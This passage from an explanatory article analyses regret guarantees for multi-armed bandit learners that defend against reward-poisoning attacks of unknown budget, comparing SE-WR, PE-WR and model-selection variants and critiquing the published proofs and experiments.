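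This extra loss doesn't change the order of the guarantee as long as the assumed budget C is at most √(T/K). KC is then at most √(KT), which the learner might lose anyway when the gaps are small. With ten arms and 100 million rounds, the budget can be up to about 3,200.

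## How is the bound √(KT) + KC² obtained when the budget is unknown?

SE-WR requires the attack budget C as input, so a learner that doesn't know C has to guess it, and a guess that is far too low or far too high raises regret. Wang and colleagues therefore designed PE-WR (phase elimination with wide confidence radius), which starts with a large guess and lowers it during the run. They prove that its regret is Õ(√(KT) + KC²) for every C, although the algorithm never uses C.

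### Short phases first, with the most caution

PE-WR divides the run into phases, numbered from 0. Phase 0 lasts K rounds, and each later phase is twice as long as the one before. A phase of length L works as follows.

1. The learner sets the assumed budget to Ĉ = min{√(T/K), 2^(H−h−1)}, where h is the number of the phase and H is log₂T, rounded up, minus 1.
2. It divides the L rounds equally among the remaining arms. Each arm gets n pulls, and n is at least L/K because at most K arms remain.
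3. It averages each arm's reports from this phase alone, and removes every arm whose average is more than 2(w + Ĉ/n) below the highest. The allowance for chance is w = √(log(2KH/δ)/n).

The rule in step 3 is the one SE-WR uses, apart from a slightly smaller logarithm. The main differences are that Ĉ eventually halves from one phase to the next, and that the learner ignores reports from earlier phases when it decides which arms to remove. An attack on one phase therefore can't distort the averages in the next, but the learner never restores an arm it has removed.

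With ten arms and a million rounds, H is 19 and √(T/K) is about 316. The last column of the table gives the most an attack of 32 could change one arm's average if all ten arms remain.

| Phase | Rounds | Pulls per arm | Assumed budget | Effect of an attack of 32 on an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 316 | 32 |
| 5 | 320 | 32 | 316 | 1 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 512 | 316 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 1,024 | 256 | 0.031 |
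| 13 | 81,920 | 8,192 | 32 | 0.004 |
| 14 | 163,840 | 16,384 | 16 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 327,680 | 32,768 | 8 | 0.001 |

Phase 16 would last 655,360 rounds, but the run ends after 344,650 of them.

The learner needs to be most cautious at the start, when mistakes do the most damage. In phase 5, an attack of 32 can change an average by 1, enough to reverse the order of any two arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learner then removed the best arm, it would lose the full gap in each of the remaining 999,370 rounds. In phase 14, the same attack can change an average by only 0.002, so it can make the learner confuse two arms only if they are nearly equal or if chance errors add to its effect.

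Allowing for an attack of size Ĉ adds about the same regret in every phase. The allowance can keep arms in play that are up to 2ĈK/L worse than the best arm. The learner then plays them in the next phase, which lasts 2L rounds, so the allowance adds at most 4KĈ to the regret, whatever L is. A learner that must limit its total allowance should therefore use most of it early.

### Where √(KT) and KC log T come from

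Suppose first that the best arm is still on the list, and consider an arm that survives a phase of length L. Its average is at most 2(w + Ĉ/n) below the highest one, so it is no further than that below the best arm's average. Both of these averages may be wrong by up to w for chance and C/n for the actual attack. The surviving arm's true gap is therefore at most

4w + 2(Ĉ + C)/n.

The next phase has 2L rounds. Multiplying by 2L, and using the fact that n is at least L/K, gives a loss in that phase of at most

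8√(KL log(2KH/δ)) + 4KC + 4KĈ.

The total regret comes from adding each of these terms over all the phases.

- The allowance for chance grows with √L, and L doubles from phase to phase. The sum of such a series is less than four times its last term. Since no completed phase is longer than T, the total is of order √(KT), times the square root of a small logarithm.
- The actual attack adds up to 4KC in each phase. There are at most about log₂T phases, so the total is of order KC log T.
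- The assumed budget adds up to 4KĈ in each phase. It is never more than √(T/K), and K√(T/K) equals √(KT), so the total is of order √(KT) log T.

The very first phase adds at most K, since it lasts K rounds.

The Õ notation omits the logarithms in all three terms. It also allows KC to be dropped, because KC is at most KC² when C ≥ 1 and at most K when C < 1. The phases in which the best arm is on the list then contribute only √(KT).

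The last of the three totals is an overestimate. In the example, the assumed budget stays at 316 throughout phases 0 to 9, and the formula adds about 12,600 for each of them. But those ten phases last only 10,230 rounds together, so their combined regret can't exceed 10,230.

The published theorem gives this term as √T log T, without the factor √K. That would be correct if the cap were √T/K, as the preprint by Wang and colleagues prints it. However, the proof sets aside budgets above the cap on the ground that KC² then exceeds T and the bound holds trivially. This requires a cap of √(T/K), because KC² can be smaller than T when C is just above √T/K. With the correct cap, the term is √(KT) log T, and the final bound is still Õ(√(KT) + KC²).

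### What happens if the learner loses the best arm

As long as the assumed budget is at least C, the learner keeps the best arm with high probability, just as SE-WR does with a known budget. But the assumed budget may eventually fall below C. Let L be the length of the first phase in which it does, and suppose the attacker makes the learner remove the best arm at the end of that phase.

The learner removes the best arm only if another arm's average is ahead by more than 2w + 2Ĉ/n. Chance can account for at most 2w of that lead, and the attack for at most 2C/n. The leading arm's true mean is therefore at most

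2(C − Ĉ)/n

below that of the best arm. This is less than 2CK/L. The allowances for chance cancel, so the loss depends only on how far the true budget exceeds the assumed one. The leading arm stays on the list, and it is a good substitute for the best arm because a long phase makes 2CK/L small.

The attacker may use the next phase to remove the substitute too. But that phase is twice as long, so the new substitute is at most CK/L worse than the old one. The losses keep halving, so their total stays below 4CK/L per round.

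To get the total loss, the proof multiplies this by the number of rounds still to come. The assumed budget has just fallen below C and halves in each phase, so at most about log₂C phases remain before it reaches 1, where the schedule ends. Since the phases double in length, all the remaining play is at most of order C × L. The total extra loss is then of order

(CK/L) × (CL) = KC².

The length L cancels, leaving two factors of C. One arises because a larger budget increases the damage the attack does per round. The other arises because a larger budget makes the learner vulnerable sooner, so more rounds remain after that point.

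For ten arms, a million rounds and C = 32, the assumed budget equals C in phase 13 and falls below it in phase 14, which has 163,840 rounds. If the learner loses the best arm there, the best remaining arm is worse by at most

2 × 32 × 10 / 163,840,

or about 0.004 per round. A second loss in phase 15 could raise this to 0.006. Over phases 15 and 16, the extra loss is at most about 3,300, well below KC² = 10,240.

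The difference arises because the proof overestimates the remaining play as C × L, which here is about 5.2 million rounds, more than five times the whole horizon. Only about 672,000 rounds follow phase 14, roughly four times L. More generally, the definition of the assumed budget implies that L is more than KT/(4C) when the learner first becomes vulnerable. The remaining play is therefore less than (4C/K) × L, and the extra loss is of order C², without the factor K.

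The factor of K is still necessary for a single bound to hold for every budget. When C exceeds √(T/K), the learner may eliminate the best arm in an early phase and have regret of order T. At C = √(T/K), KC² equals T, while C² equals only T/K. Similarly, the bound for the earlier phased algorithm for linear bandits by Bogunovic and colleagues contains a plain C² for budgets up to a limit, but a larger multiple of C² if it has to hold for all budgets.

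In this example, an attack of 32 would almost never succeed. With δ = K/T, the learner removes an arm in phase 14 only if its average trails by more than 0.067, of which 0.065 allows for chance. The attacker can change the difference between two averages by at most 0.002. If the averages otherwise equal the true means, removing the best arm takes a budget of more than 630 in any phase. A budget of 642 is enough in phase 0 if the attacker can report any number, because a single report of about −641 for the best arm makes the learner remove it in the first ten rounds. The learner then loses the full gap in every later round.

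### A simpler learner with the same guarantee

The learner can obtain √(KT) + KC² without the phases by running SE-WR from start to finish with an assumed budget of √(T/K).

For a known budget, the guarantee for SE-WR is of order √(KT log T) + KC. Replacing C with √(T/K) turns the second term into √(KT), so the regret is Õ(√(KT)) for every attack up to √(T/K). Beyond that, the learner may remove the best arm early and have linear regret. Wang and colleagues write this as a bound in two pieces:

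- Õ(√(KT)) if C is at most of order √(T/K);
- O(T) if C is larger.

This learner also satisfies the bound Õ(√(KT) + KC²). When the budget C is at most √(T/K), its regret is Õ(√(KT)). When C is larger, KC² exceeds T, and no learner's regret can exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

SE-WR's two-piece guarantee is smaller than PE-WR's for a wide range of budgets. KC² overtakes √(KT) when C is (T/K)^(1/4), and from there up to √(T/K), PE-WR's guarantee keeps rising while SE-WR's stays level. The table compares them for ten arms and a million rounds, where that range runs from about 18 to 316, leaving out constants and logarithms.

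| Attack budget C | PE-WR: √(KT) + KC² | SE-WR with assumed budget √(T/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 4,200 | 3,200 |
| 32 | 13,400 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 103,200 | 3,200 |
| 300 | 903,200 | 3,200 |
| 320 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At this horizon, the quadratic rise comes mostly from the proof, since the attacker can't remove the best arm with a budget of 100 or 300 unless chance errors are extreme. At longer horizons, PE-WR does lose more than SE-WR in the middle range. The following calculation ignores chance fluctuations and uses ten arms and ten billion rounds, so √(T/K) is about 31,600. One arm is better than the other nine by 0.01, and the attacker has a budget of 30,000.

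Against PE-WR, the attacker waits for phase 20, when each arm gets about a million pulls and the learner's assumed budget has fallen to 4,096. The attacker then lowers every report from the best arm by about 0.029, which uses up its budget and makes that arm appear 0.0186 worse than the others. The rule tolerates a difference of only 0.0180, so the learner removes the best arm and loses 0.01 in each of the remaining 9.98 billion rounds, for a total regret of about 100 million.

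SE-WR with an assumed budget of 31,600 keeps the best arm under the same attack. It removes the other nine after about 14.5 million pulls each, for a total regret of about 1.3 million. PE-WR's regret is roughly 75 times as large, because by phase 20 it allows for a smaller attack budget than SE-WR does.

Wang and colleagues compare their two-piece bound with an earlier one by He and colleagues, which for ordinary bandits becomes Õ(K√T) for budgets up to order √T. The older regret bound is larger by a factor of √K, as Wang and colleagues note, but it also covers budgets √K times as large, so each guarantee is better for some budgets. For example, a learner with ten arms that expects an attack budget between √(T/10) and √T would need the older one.

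### What "tight" means for the C² term

Wang and colleagues call the bound for PE-WR tight in both T and C, and in their slides they say the same of all their upper bounds, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the lower bound doesn't imply that an attack with budget C must cause about C² regret for every such learner.

That lower bound comes from the two-world argument. For a learner with clean regret of about √T, the argument applies only when the budget C is of order √T or more. The exponent is 2 because C² is the smallest power of C that reaches T when C is about √T.

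The paper also writes the result as Ω(√T + C²), which cannot be a valid lower bound on regret for every value of C. With ten billion rounds and a budget of 10,000, such a bound would require regret of at least about 100 million, up to a constant. But for ten arms, SE-WR with an assumed budget of √(T/K) guarantees regret of at most about 316,000, before constants and logarithms. Constants cannot account for the difference as T grows, because at a budget of T^0.4 the lower bound would grow as T^0.8, while SE-WR's guarantee grows only as √T, ignoring logarithms.

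The C² term therefore marks a threshold. For a fixed number of arms, a learner can have regret of about √T, apart from logarithmic factors, both without an attack and under any attack with a budget up to about √T. Once the budget is a large enough multiple of √T, an attack can force linear regret on any learner that has regret of about √T without one. The C² term also reaches order T at a budget of about √T, but for smaller budgets the best possible regret doesn't grow in proportion to C².

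Bogunovic and colleagues' bound for an unknown budget rises above the clean regret once C passes T^(1/4). In 2020, they left open how much of the extra regret was avoidable for budgets between T^(1/4) and √T. For a fixed number of arms and dimensions, their algorithm for a known budget avoids nearly all of it. Its regret is at most of order √T + C log T, so running it with an assumed budget of √T gives regret of at most about √T log T throughout that range. Later, He and colleagues stated their result directly as a threshold, with near-optimal regret for budgets up to √T, linear regret for larger budgets, and a lower bound of the same shape.

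### Why use PE-WR at all?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PE-WR's bound has the same order as SE-WR's two-piece bound, but they prefer PE-WR because they consider a fixed assumption of √(T/K) unsatisfactory in practice, especially when the actual attack is small. SE-WR allows for the full √(T/K) until the end, even without an attack. PE-WR reduces that allowance, so its late phases are almost as strict as those of an algorithm without protection. They therefore expect PE-WR to perform better in experiments, and in their simulation without an attack it had lower regret than SE-WR with the fixed assumption.

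PE-WR's advantage over SE-WR doesn't follow from the formulas alone. For the ten advertisements and 100 million visitors, with no attack and every average equal to its true mean, SE-WR with an assumed budget of √(T/K) = 3,162 loses about 112,000 clicks, while PE-WR loses about 118,000. PE-WR's assumed budget has fallen to 256 by the time it removes the inferior advertisements, but the benefit is cancelled because it discards the reports from all earlier phases and can remove an advertisement only at the end of a phase.

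## Can a learner survive a larger unknown budget by accepting more regret when nobody attacks?

A learner can survive a larger unknown budget by accepting more clean regret, meaning regret when nobody attacks, because in the two-world argument the budget that is enough to defeat a learner grows with its clean regret. PE-WR, and SE-WR with an assumed budget of √(T/K), both have clean regret of about √(KT), and a budget of order √T is enough to defeat them. A learner that explores more has higher clean regret, but the attacker has to falsify more reports to defeat it.

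### Limits on the exponents

Suppose that, for a fixed number of arms, a learner guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every budget C without knowing C. Here α is at least 1/2 and less than 1. Without an attack, its regret is at most of order T^α, so some attack with a budget of that same order makes its regret linear. The guarantee has to allow for this attack. Putting C = T^α into it gives

T^α + T^(αβ),

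which reaches order T only if αβ is at least 1. The exponent β must therefore be at least 1/α.

Wang and colleagues prove this limit and a similar one for multiplicative guarantees of the form T^α · C^β, where any C below 1 counts as 1. The same substitution, with C of order T^α, turns the guarantee into T^(α + αβ). This must grow at least linearly in T, so β must be at least 1/α − 1.

| Clean regret | Best additive form | Best multiplicative form | Budget at which both reach T |
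|---|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) + C² | C · T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) + C^(3/2) | C^(1/2) · T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) + C^(4/3) | C^(1/3) · T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |

The first and last columns of the table are identical. Over a million rounds, moving from the first row to the second raises the budget the learner can withstand from about 1,000 to about 10,000, and clean regret by the same factor of ten. The lower powers of C further down the table are not an overall improvement, because those guarantees start from a higher clean regret. Like the C² term for PE-WR, these exponents only indicate the budget at which regret can become linear.

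### Running many assumed budgets at once

To withstand budgets above √T, Wang and colleagues use model selection, a technique for choosing among several algorithms while they run. Their algorithm, MS-SE-WR, maintains about log₂T copies of SE-WR-Stop, or 20 copies for a million rounds. The copies assume budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the true budget is 700, the copies that assume 512 or less may fail. Of the remaining copies, which are all safe, the one that assumes 1,024 has the best guarantee because it assumes the smallest budget.

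A separate algorithm, called the master, treats the copies as arms. In each round it draws a copy at random, pulls the arm that copy selects, and adjusts its probabilities of drawing each copy according to the reported reward. Only the drawn copy uses that reward to update.

The analysis comes from Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*. They split the regret into what the master loses by not always following the best copy and what the best copy loses compared with the best arm. The second part is larger than the copy's usual regret, because the copy learns only when the master draws it. If that happens with probability p, the copy has learned from only pT rounds by the end. Suppose its regret over n rounds is c√n. Its average loss per round is then c/√(pT), and over all T rounds this adds up to

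c√(T/p).

For the right copy of SE-WR-Stop, the multiplicative known-budget bound gives c = √(KC), ignoring logarithms. The remaining problem is to keep p from becoming too small, and Wang and colleagues consider two masters that do this in different ways.

EXP3.P gives every copy a minimum probability p. These compulsory draws lose up to about pT, since many go to bad copies, so the total is about pT + c√(T/p). The best p depends on the unknown C. Setting p = T^(−1/3) without regard to C gives a regret of order c · T^(2/3), or

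√(KC) · T^(2/3).

CORRAL, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2017, allows much smaller probabilities. When a copy's probability falls to a new low, CORRAL raises the learning rate for that copy, so its probability can recover quickly if it starts to do well. In the regret bound, this produces a negative term of about −√T/p, which offsets the copy's slow learning. Whatever p is, c√(T/p) − √T/p is at most c²√T/4. The regret is therefore of order c²√T, or

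KC√T.

In their first preprint, Wang and colleagues attached each of these bounds to the other master.

If CORRAL knew C, it could set its learning rate to match the best copy's regret of √(KCT). *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) points out that the original analysis of CORRAL requires this learning rate, so it does not help when the budget is unknown. The version by Pacchiano and colleagues uses a learning rate that does not depend on C, but its regret squares c, the factor multiplying √T in the best copy's regret. The multiplicative bound for SE-WR-Stop is useful here because its factor contains √C, which becomes only C when squared. If Wang and colleagues had instead started from the additive bound, converted into the product C√(KT), CORRAL's bound would have been KC²√T.

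In general, no master can match its best copy without knowing how fast that copy's regret grows. Pacchiano and colleagues prove this with an argument like the one about two worlds. Suppose one copy does badly at first. In one world it never improves, so a master that keeps trying it loses too much. In the other it soon switches to an arm better than any the other copies use, so a master that gave up on it early misses the improvement. They also construct a case where one copy has no regret but every master has regret of nearly √T.

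### Does the theorem allow for an attacker?

Pacchiano and colleagues study a setting with no attacker, where each reward is a mean plus random noise. Their proof requires that the reward a copy would earn in a given round not depend on whether the master draws that copy. Even without corrupted rewards, meeting this condition takes an extra step. When the master draws a copy, the copy first makes its own choice and learns from the result. It then replays a randomly selected strategy from its own past, and the master uses only the reward from this replay.

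An attacker who acts after the draw can violate this condition. When the copies recommend different arms, the attacker can infer something about which copy the master drew from the chosen arm, and then falsify only the reports for good copies. Since the master divides each reward by the probability p of drawing that copy, it magnifies a false report about a rarely drawn copy by 1/p, the same weakness that Tsallis-INF has.

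Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to MS-SE-WR without addressing this problem, so their proof for that algorithm is incomplete. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that EXP3.P's randomization is less effective against an attacker who sees the chosen arm.

Related work on corruption does not supply the missing step. Zhao and colleagues also consider a master algorithm whose copies assume budgets that double from one copy to the next, but their adversary fixes the corruption before the learner acts. They object to the theorem for a different reason, calling it very restrictive to require that the set of available options come from the same distribution in every round. This requirement is harmless in an ordinary bandit, where the arms never change.

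Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study problems in which an action can change the situation the learner faces next. Their algorithm has regret of about √T + C without being given the budget. Ordinary bandits are a special case of their setting, and the two-world argument rules out this guarantee for them when the attacker sees the chosen arm. The result must therefore depend on a weaker adversary or on a budget that counts more than the changes to chosen actions.

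The bounds for MS-SE-WR may nevertheless be correct. A rough calculation for EXP3.P supports them, assuming that reports stay between 0 and 1. The minimum probability of T^(−1/3) limits the magnification to T^(1/3), so an attacker can shift the master's estimated total for any copy by at most C · T^(1/3). The extra loss should be about that size. For C below T^(2/3), this is less than √C · T^(2/3), so it fits within the published bound. For larger C, the published bound exceeds T and holds trivially.

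CORRAL's probabilities can fall much lower, so the magnification can be far greater. But the negative term of about √T/p offsets the shift of up to C/p as long as C is below √T, up to logarithmic factors. When C is above √T, the bound of KC√T is again trivial.

These calculations leave out the replayed strategies and the master's test for discarding copies whose two rewards differ too much. An attacker might be able to use that test to make the master discard a good copy. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pacchiano and colleagues prove that this cannot happen, so the bounds for MS-SE-WR are plausible but unproved against attacks.

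### How the guarantees compare

To compare the bounds as published, we write the budget as C = T^β and find the power of T in each regret bound. The table lists these powers for a fixed number of arms, ignoring logarithms. A value of 1 means the guarantee is no better than linear regret.

| β | PE-WR | MS-SE-WR with CORRAL | MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P | SE-WR assuming √T | SE-WR assuming T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
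| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4/9 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exponent is 1/2 + β for CORRAL and 2/3 + β/2 for EXP3.P. The two are equal at β = 1/3, and EXP3.P has the better bound for larger budgets. PE-WR's exponent is 2β once β exceeds 1/4, and it equals EXP3.P's at β = 4/9. CORRAL's bound is never better than PE-WR's while either is sublinear, so the threshold at β = 1/3 matters only for choosing between CORRAL and EXP3.P as the master.

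With ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, PE-WR has a smaller regret bound than EXP3.P for budgets up to about 215. EXP3.P's bound is smaller for budgets from there to 1,000, where it reaches one million.

SE-WR can keep regret sublinear for budgets between √T and T^(2/3) without a master if it assumes a larger budget from the start, as the last column of the table shows. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the EXP3.P version stays sublinear in this range, where PE-WR's bound is useless. SE-WR has the same exponent in its clean regret as EXP3.P and withstands budgets up to the same power of T, with lower regret in between. For ten arms and a million rounds, SE-WR with an assumed budget of 1,000 has a regret bound of about 13,200 for every attack up to 1,000, while the EXP3.P bound is already 31,600 at a budget of 1. SE-WR's guarantee also doesn't depend on the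 disputed use of the model-selection theorem.

Wang and colleagues note that their lower bounds do not rule out algorithms with regret of order T^α + C^(1/α) when α is above 1/2. For a fixed number of arms, SE-WR with an assumed budget of T^α achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Its regret is about T^α for attacks up to T^α, and for larger attacks C^(1/α) exceeds T, so the bound holds trivially.

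### The price of a chosen tolerance

The learner can therefore decide how large an attack it wants to withstand and give that number, B, to SE-WR as its assumed budget. Its regret is then

Õ(√(KT) + KB)

for every attack up to B, including no attack at all.

Some of this clean regret is unavoidable. By the earlier calculation with K arms, a deterministic learner that withstands every attack up to B must incur clean regret of at least about (K − 1)B/2 on some problem, and even an unprotected learner must incur about √(KT). The following table compares these limits with SE-WR's guarantee for ten arms and a million rounds, omitting the constants and logarithms in the published bounds.

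| Tolerance B | Clean regret that no deterministic learner can avoid | SE-WR's bound: √(KT) + KB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 4,200 |
| 316 | 3,200 | 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | 13,200 |
| 10,000 | 45,000 | 103,200 |
| 50,000 | 225,000 | 503,200 |

When the tolerance B exceeds √(T/K), which is 316 here, KB is larger than √(KT), so SE-WR's bound is at most 2KB. The lower limit is at least KB/4, because K − 1 is at least half of K. The two therefore differ by a factor of at most 8, apart from the omitted constants and logarithms. For learners that randomize their choices, the lower limit is half as large, so the factor is at most 16. This comparison is calculated from the cited bounds; Wang and colleagues do not state it as a theorem.

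When rewards have no noise, the regret that a larger tolerance adds in the absence of an attack can be calculated almost exactly. SE-WR withstands attacks up to twice its assumed budget, so a learner that needs to tolerate a budget of B can assume B/2. Leaving out the allowance for chance, the learner then pulls an arm with gap Δ about B/Δ times before eliminating it, which adds about B to the regret. The K − 1 inferior arms together add about (K − 1)B.

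A deterministic learner can hardly do better. In the earlier calculation, the hidden arm was 1/4 better than the apparent best arm and the other arms were 1/4 worse, so each false report had to change the reward by the sum of both differences. If the hidden arm is only slightly better, each false report has to change the reward by little more than the second difference, and the budget the attacker needs falls from 2R/(K − 1) to just above R/(K − 1). Regret under attack still grows linearly, though more slowly. A learner that keeps its regret sublinear under every attack up to B therefore needs clean regret of nearly (K − 1)B. With ten arms, tolerating each additional unit of attack budget adds about nine units of clean regret.

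In the worst case, a better way of adapting to the unknown budget can improve this trade-off only by constant and logarithmic factors. An attacker with a budget of C may do nothing, so no regret guarantee that covers attacks up to C can be lower than the clean regret. SE-WR keeps its regret bound at the level of its clean regret for every attack up to B, and a learner with the same clean regret cannot withstand attacks much larger than B. Adaptation can still reduce regret on easier problems, where the gaps are wide or the attacker uses its budget badly.

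## Do experiments on defended learners agree with the theory?

Published experiments broadly agree with the theory. Unprotected learners fail under attack, protected ones lose less, and protection adds regret when nobody attacks. But the attack budgets in the main experiments are so large that the guarantees allow almost any loss, so good results in those experiments can't confirm the guarantees.

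Wang and colleagues ran those experiments on their own algorithms. Each of ten arms gives a reward of 0 or 1, with means that fall from 0.90 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. A run lasts 200,000 rounds, the attack budget is 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000, and each result averages ten runs. A learner that picks arms at random would have a regret of about 45,000 per run, and one that always pulls the worst arm would have a regret of 90,000.

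The attacker uses the method that Jun and colleagues designed against UCB, with a margin of 0.1. It picks an inferior arm at random as its target and lowers the reported rewards of the other arms until the budget runs out. The older algorithms in the comparison are UCB, successive elimination, BARBAR, and two from Lykouris and colleagues. One of those two runs a fast and a slow copy of the same learner and is given the budget. The other is a layered version that runs without that information.

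### Which learners stayed sublinear

Wang and colleagues also ran a version with wider gaps between the arms' means. The best arm still has a mean of 0.9, but the next has 0.7 and the rest descend to 0.3. The table gives their reading of the regret curves.

| Learner | Knows C? | Narrow gaps | Wide gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR and SE-WR-Stop | yes | sublinear at all three attack budgets | robust at all three |
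| Fast and slow copies | yes | poor at all three | worse as the budget grows |
| Layered elimination | no | sublinear without an attack, poor at 6,000, fails at 9,000 | sublinear up to 3,000, poor at 6,000, fails at 9,000 |
| PE-WR | no | better than the older algorithms at 6,000, not sublinear at 9,000 | sublinear at every budget |
| MS-SE-WR | no | still sublinear at 9,000 | sublinear at every budget |

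With narrow gaps, none of the older algorithms kept regret sublinear at 9,000. This fits the theory, because the algorithms designed for corruption rely on the adversary acting before the learner chooses an arm.

The curves for SE-WR-Stop look linear even without an attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its stopping rule. If every average equaled its true mean, the learner would stop eliminating arms at about round 62,000, with only the arms with means of 0.90 and 0.85 left. It would then split its pulls between them and lose 0.025 per round on average until the end. Plain SE-WR would keep eliminating and remove the second-best arm at about round 102,000.

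### The tested budgets are far above the thresholds

With ten arms and 200,000 rounds, √(T/K) is about 141, √T is about 447 and T^(2/3) is about 3,420. SE-WR with its fixed assumption guarantees regret of about √(KT) for budgets up to √(T/K), and the smallest positive budget in the experiments is 21 times that limit. PE-WR's bound already reaches T, the largest possible loss, at a budget of √(T/K). The next table gives the bounds at the tested budgets, omitting constants throughout and logarithms in every column except the second.

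| Budget C | SE-WR, C known: √(KT log T) + KC | PE-WR: √(KT) + KC² | MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P: √(KC) · T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 34,900 | 90 million | 592,000 |
| 6,000 | 64,900 | 360 million | 838,000 |
| 9,000 | 94,900 | 810 million | 1.03 million |

Only one entry is below the 45,000 that random play would lose, and it too exceeds 45,000 once the constants are included. The proof for SE-WR allows a loss of 8C from each inferior arm, which totals 216,000 when the budget C is 3,000.

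Wang and colleagues see the success of MS-SE-WR at a budget of 9,000 as consistent with their theory, in which multiplicative bounds are better for budgets above √T. But that advantage ends at T^(2/3), which is well below 9,000. The bound for the CORRAL version, KC√T, is about 40 million at that budget, and neither bound predicts that the algorithm will do well.

The SE-WR results are also puzzling, because Wang and colleagues report sublinear regret at an assumed budget of 9,000, where the published rule should produce linear regret. Even at 3,000, if the observed averages equal the true ones, the rule keeps all ten arms for about 162,000 rounds and the regret is about 43,600, almost as much as for random play. At 9,000, the learner cannot remove any arm before the run ends, barring extreme chance errors. Each arm gets at most 20,000 pulls, so the rule allows a difference of at least 0.9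 between two averages before it removes an arm. The largest true difference is 0.45, and the entire attack budget could add at most another 0.45. The learner should therefore pull all ten arms evenly, and its regret should grow linearly to 45,000. The code used in the experiment may have had narrower intervals than the published algorithm.

A flattening curve is also weaker evidence than it appears. The linear regret theorem concerns budgets that grow with the horizon, whereas each curve follows one run with a fixed budget. Once the attacker has used up that budget, any learner that still has the best arm can recover. Calculating from its formula, I estimate that this attack would use up a budget of 9,000 in about 25,000 rounds if the target is the arm with a mean of 0.65 and the learner pulls all arms evenly, which leaves the remaining 175,000 rounds free of attack.

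### What a worst-case test would need

Wang and colleagues used the same attack on every algorithm, but a worst-case test needs an attack designed for the learner being tested. They suggest that their algorithms could do even better under more sophisticated attacks. Their lead over the older algorithms might grow, but a better attack on a given learner can only increase that learner's regret.

An attack on PE-WR shows how large the difference can be. The attack comes from a calculation with the published rule that ignores chance, not from an experiment. It uses the first set of arms and waits until phase 10, when each arm gets 1,024 pulls and the learner tolerates averages that differ by up to about 0.373.

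1. Whenever the learner pulls the worst arm, the attacker reports a reward of 1.
2. The attacker changes enough rewards of the six best arms from 1 to 0 to bring their averages below 0.627. The other three arms are already below that level.
3. At the end of the phase, the learner removes all nine of these arms and keeps only the worst.

The attack needs a budget of about 1,500, half the smallest budget tested, and every false report is a plausible 0 or 1. After about 20,000 rounds, the learner has only the worst arm left. Its total regret is about 85,000, nearly twice that of random play. If the attacker may report any number, a single report of about 292 for the worst arm has the same effect in the first ten rounds.

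Regret also depends on which arm the attacker targets. A successful attack causes at most 10,000 regret if the target is the second-best arm, but up to 90,000 if it is the worst arm. Averaging over randomly chosen targets hides this difference. A worst-case test would instead report the highest regret found over all targets and attacks.

To check the thresholds, an experiment would also have to increase the horizon and the budget together. For example, it could set C to T^0.4, T^0.5 and T^0.6 at several horizons and measure how fast regret grows. The most damaging attack found would give only a lower bound on worst-case regret, so an upper bound over all possible attacks would still require a proof.

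An attacker can learn to find stronger attacks. *Learning to Attack* (2026) treats the choice of attack settings as a separate bandit problem and tests the resulting attacker on several learners, including one built to be robust. As the defences became stronger, the attacker shifted from brute force to stealthier, better-timed changes. This attacker alters the information a learner receives before choosing, not the rewards, but the same approach could apply to reward attacks.

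### Smaller budgets and other defences

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested a budget closer to the thresholds. Its learners see some information about each visitor before choosing, and must not favour an arm until the data show that it is better. In one experiment with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the attacker had a budget of 200, twice √T, and tried to make five arms appear to pay −4 on average. Over ten runs, the learner with corruption allowances had much lower regret and made fewer unfair choices than the unprotected learners. The defence is designed for a known budget, and the paper leaves open how to adapt it to an unknown one.

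*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tests an adaptive learner that has limited resources and does not know the corruption budget, with budgets of up to 4,000 over 80,000 rounds. At the largest budget, corruption worsened the adaptive learner's result by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an unprotected learner. However, the adaptive learner already did noticeably worse on clean data because it had to compare several assumed budgets. The paper therefore claims lower sensitivity to corruption, not better performance overall.

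Thompson sampling has a defence similar to wider confidence intervals. In *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) raise the centre of each arm's bell curve by B/(n + 1), where B is the assumed attack budget and n is the number of times the arm has been pulled, so a few falsely low rewards can't make the learner abandon a good arm. With K arms, regret is of order √(KT log K) + KB for every attack with a budget of at most B. When the budget is unknown, they recommend B = √(T log K / K), which gives nearly the same threshold as SE-WR with its fixed assumption.

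A later experiment shows how much this caution can increase losses over a short horizon. With five arms and 500 rounds, the recommended B is about 12.7. Without any attack, the protected learner lost 49.3 on average, while ordinary Thompson sampling lost 8.9. This agrees with the theory, because KB is about 63, which is large for so short a run.

### A defence learned from examples

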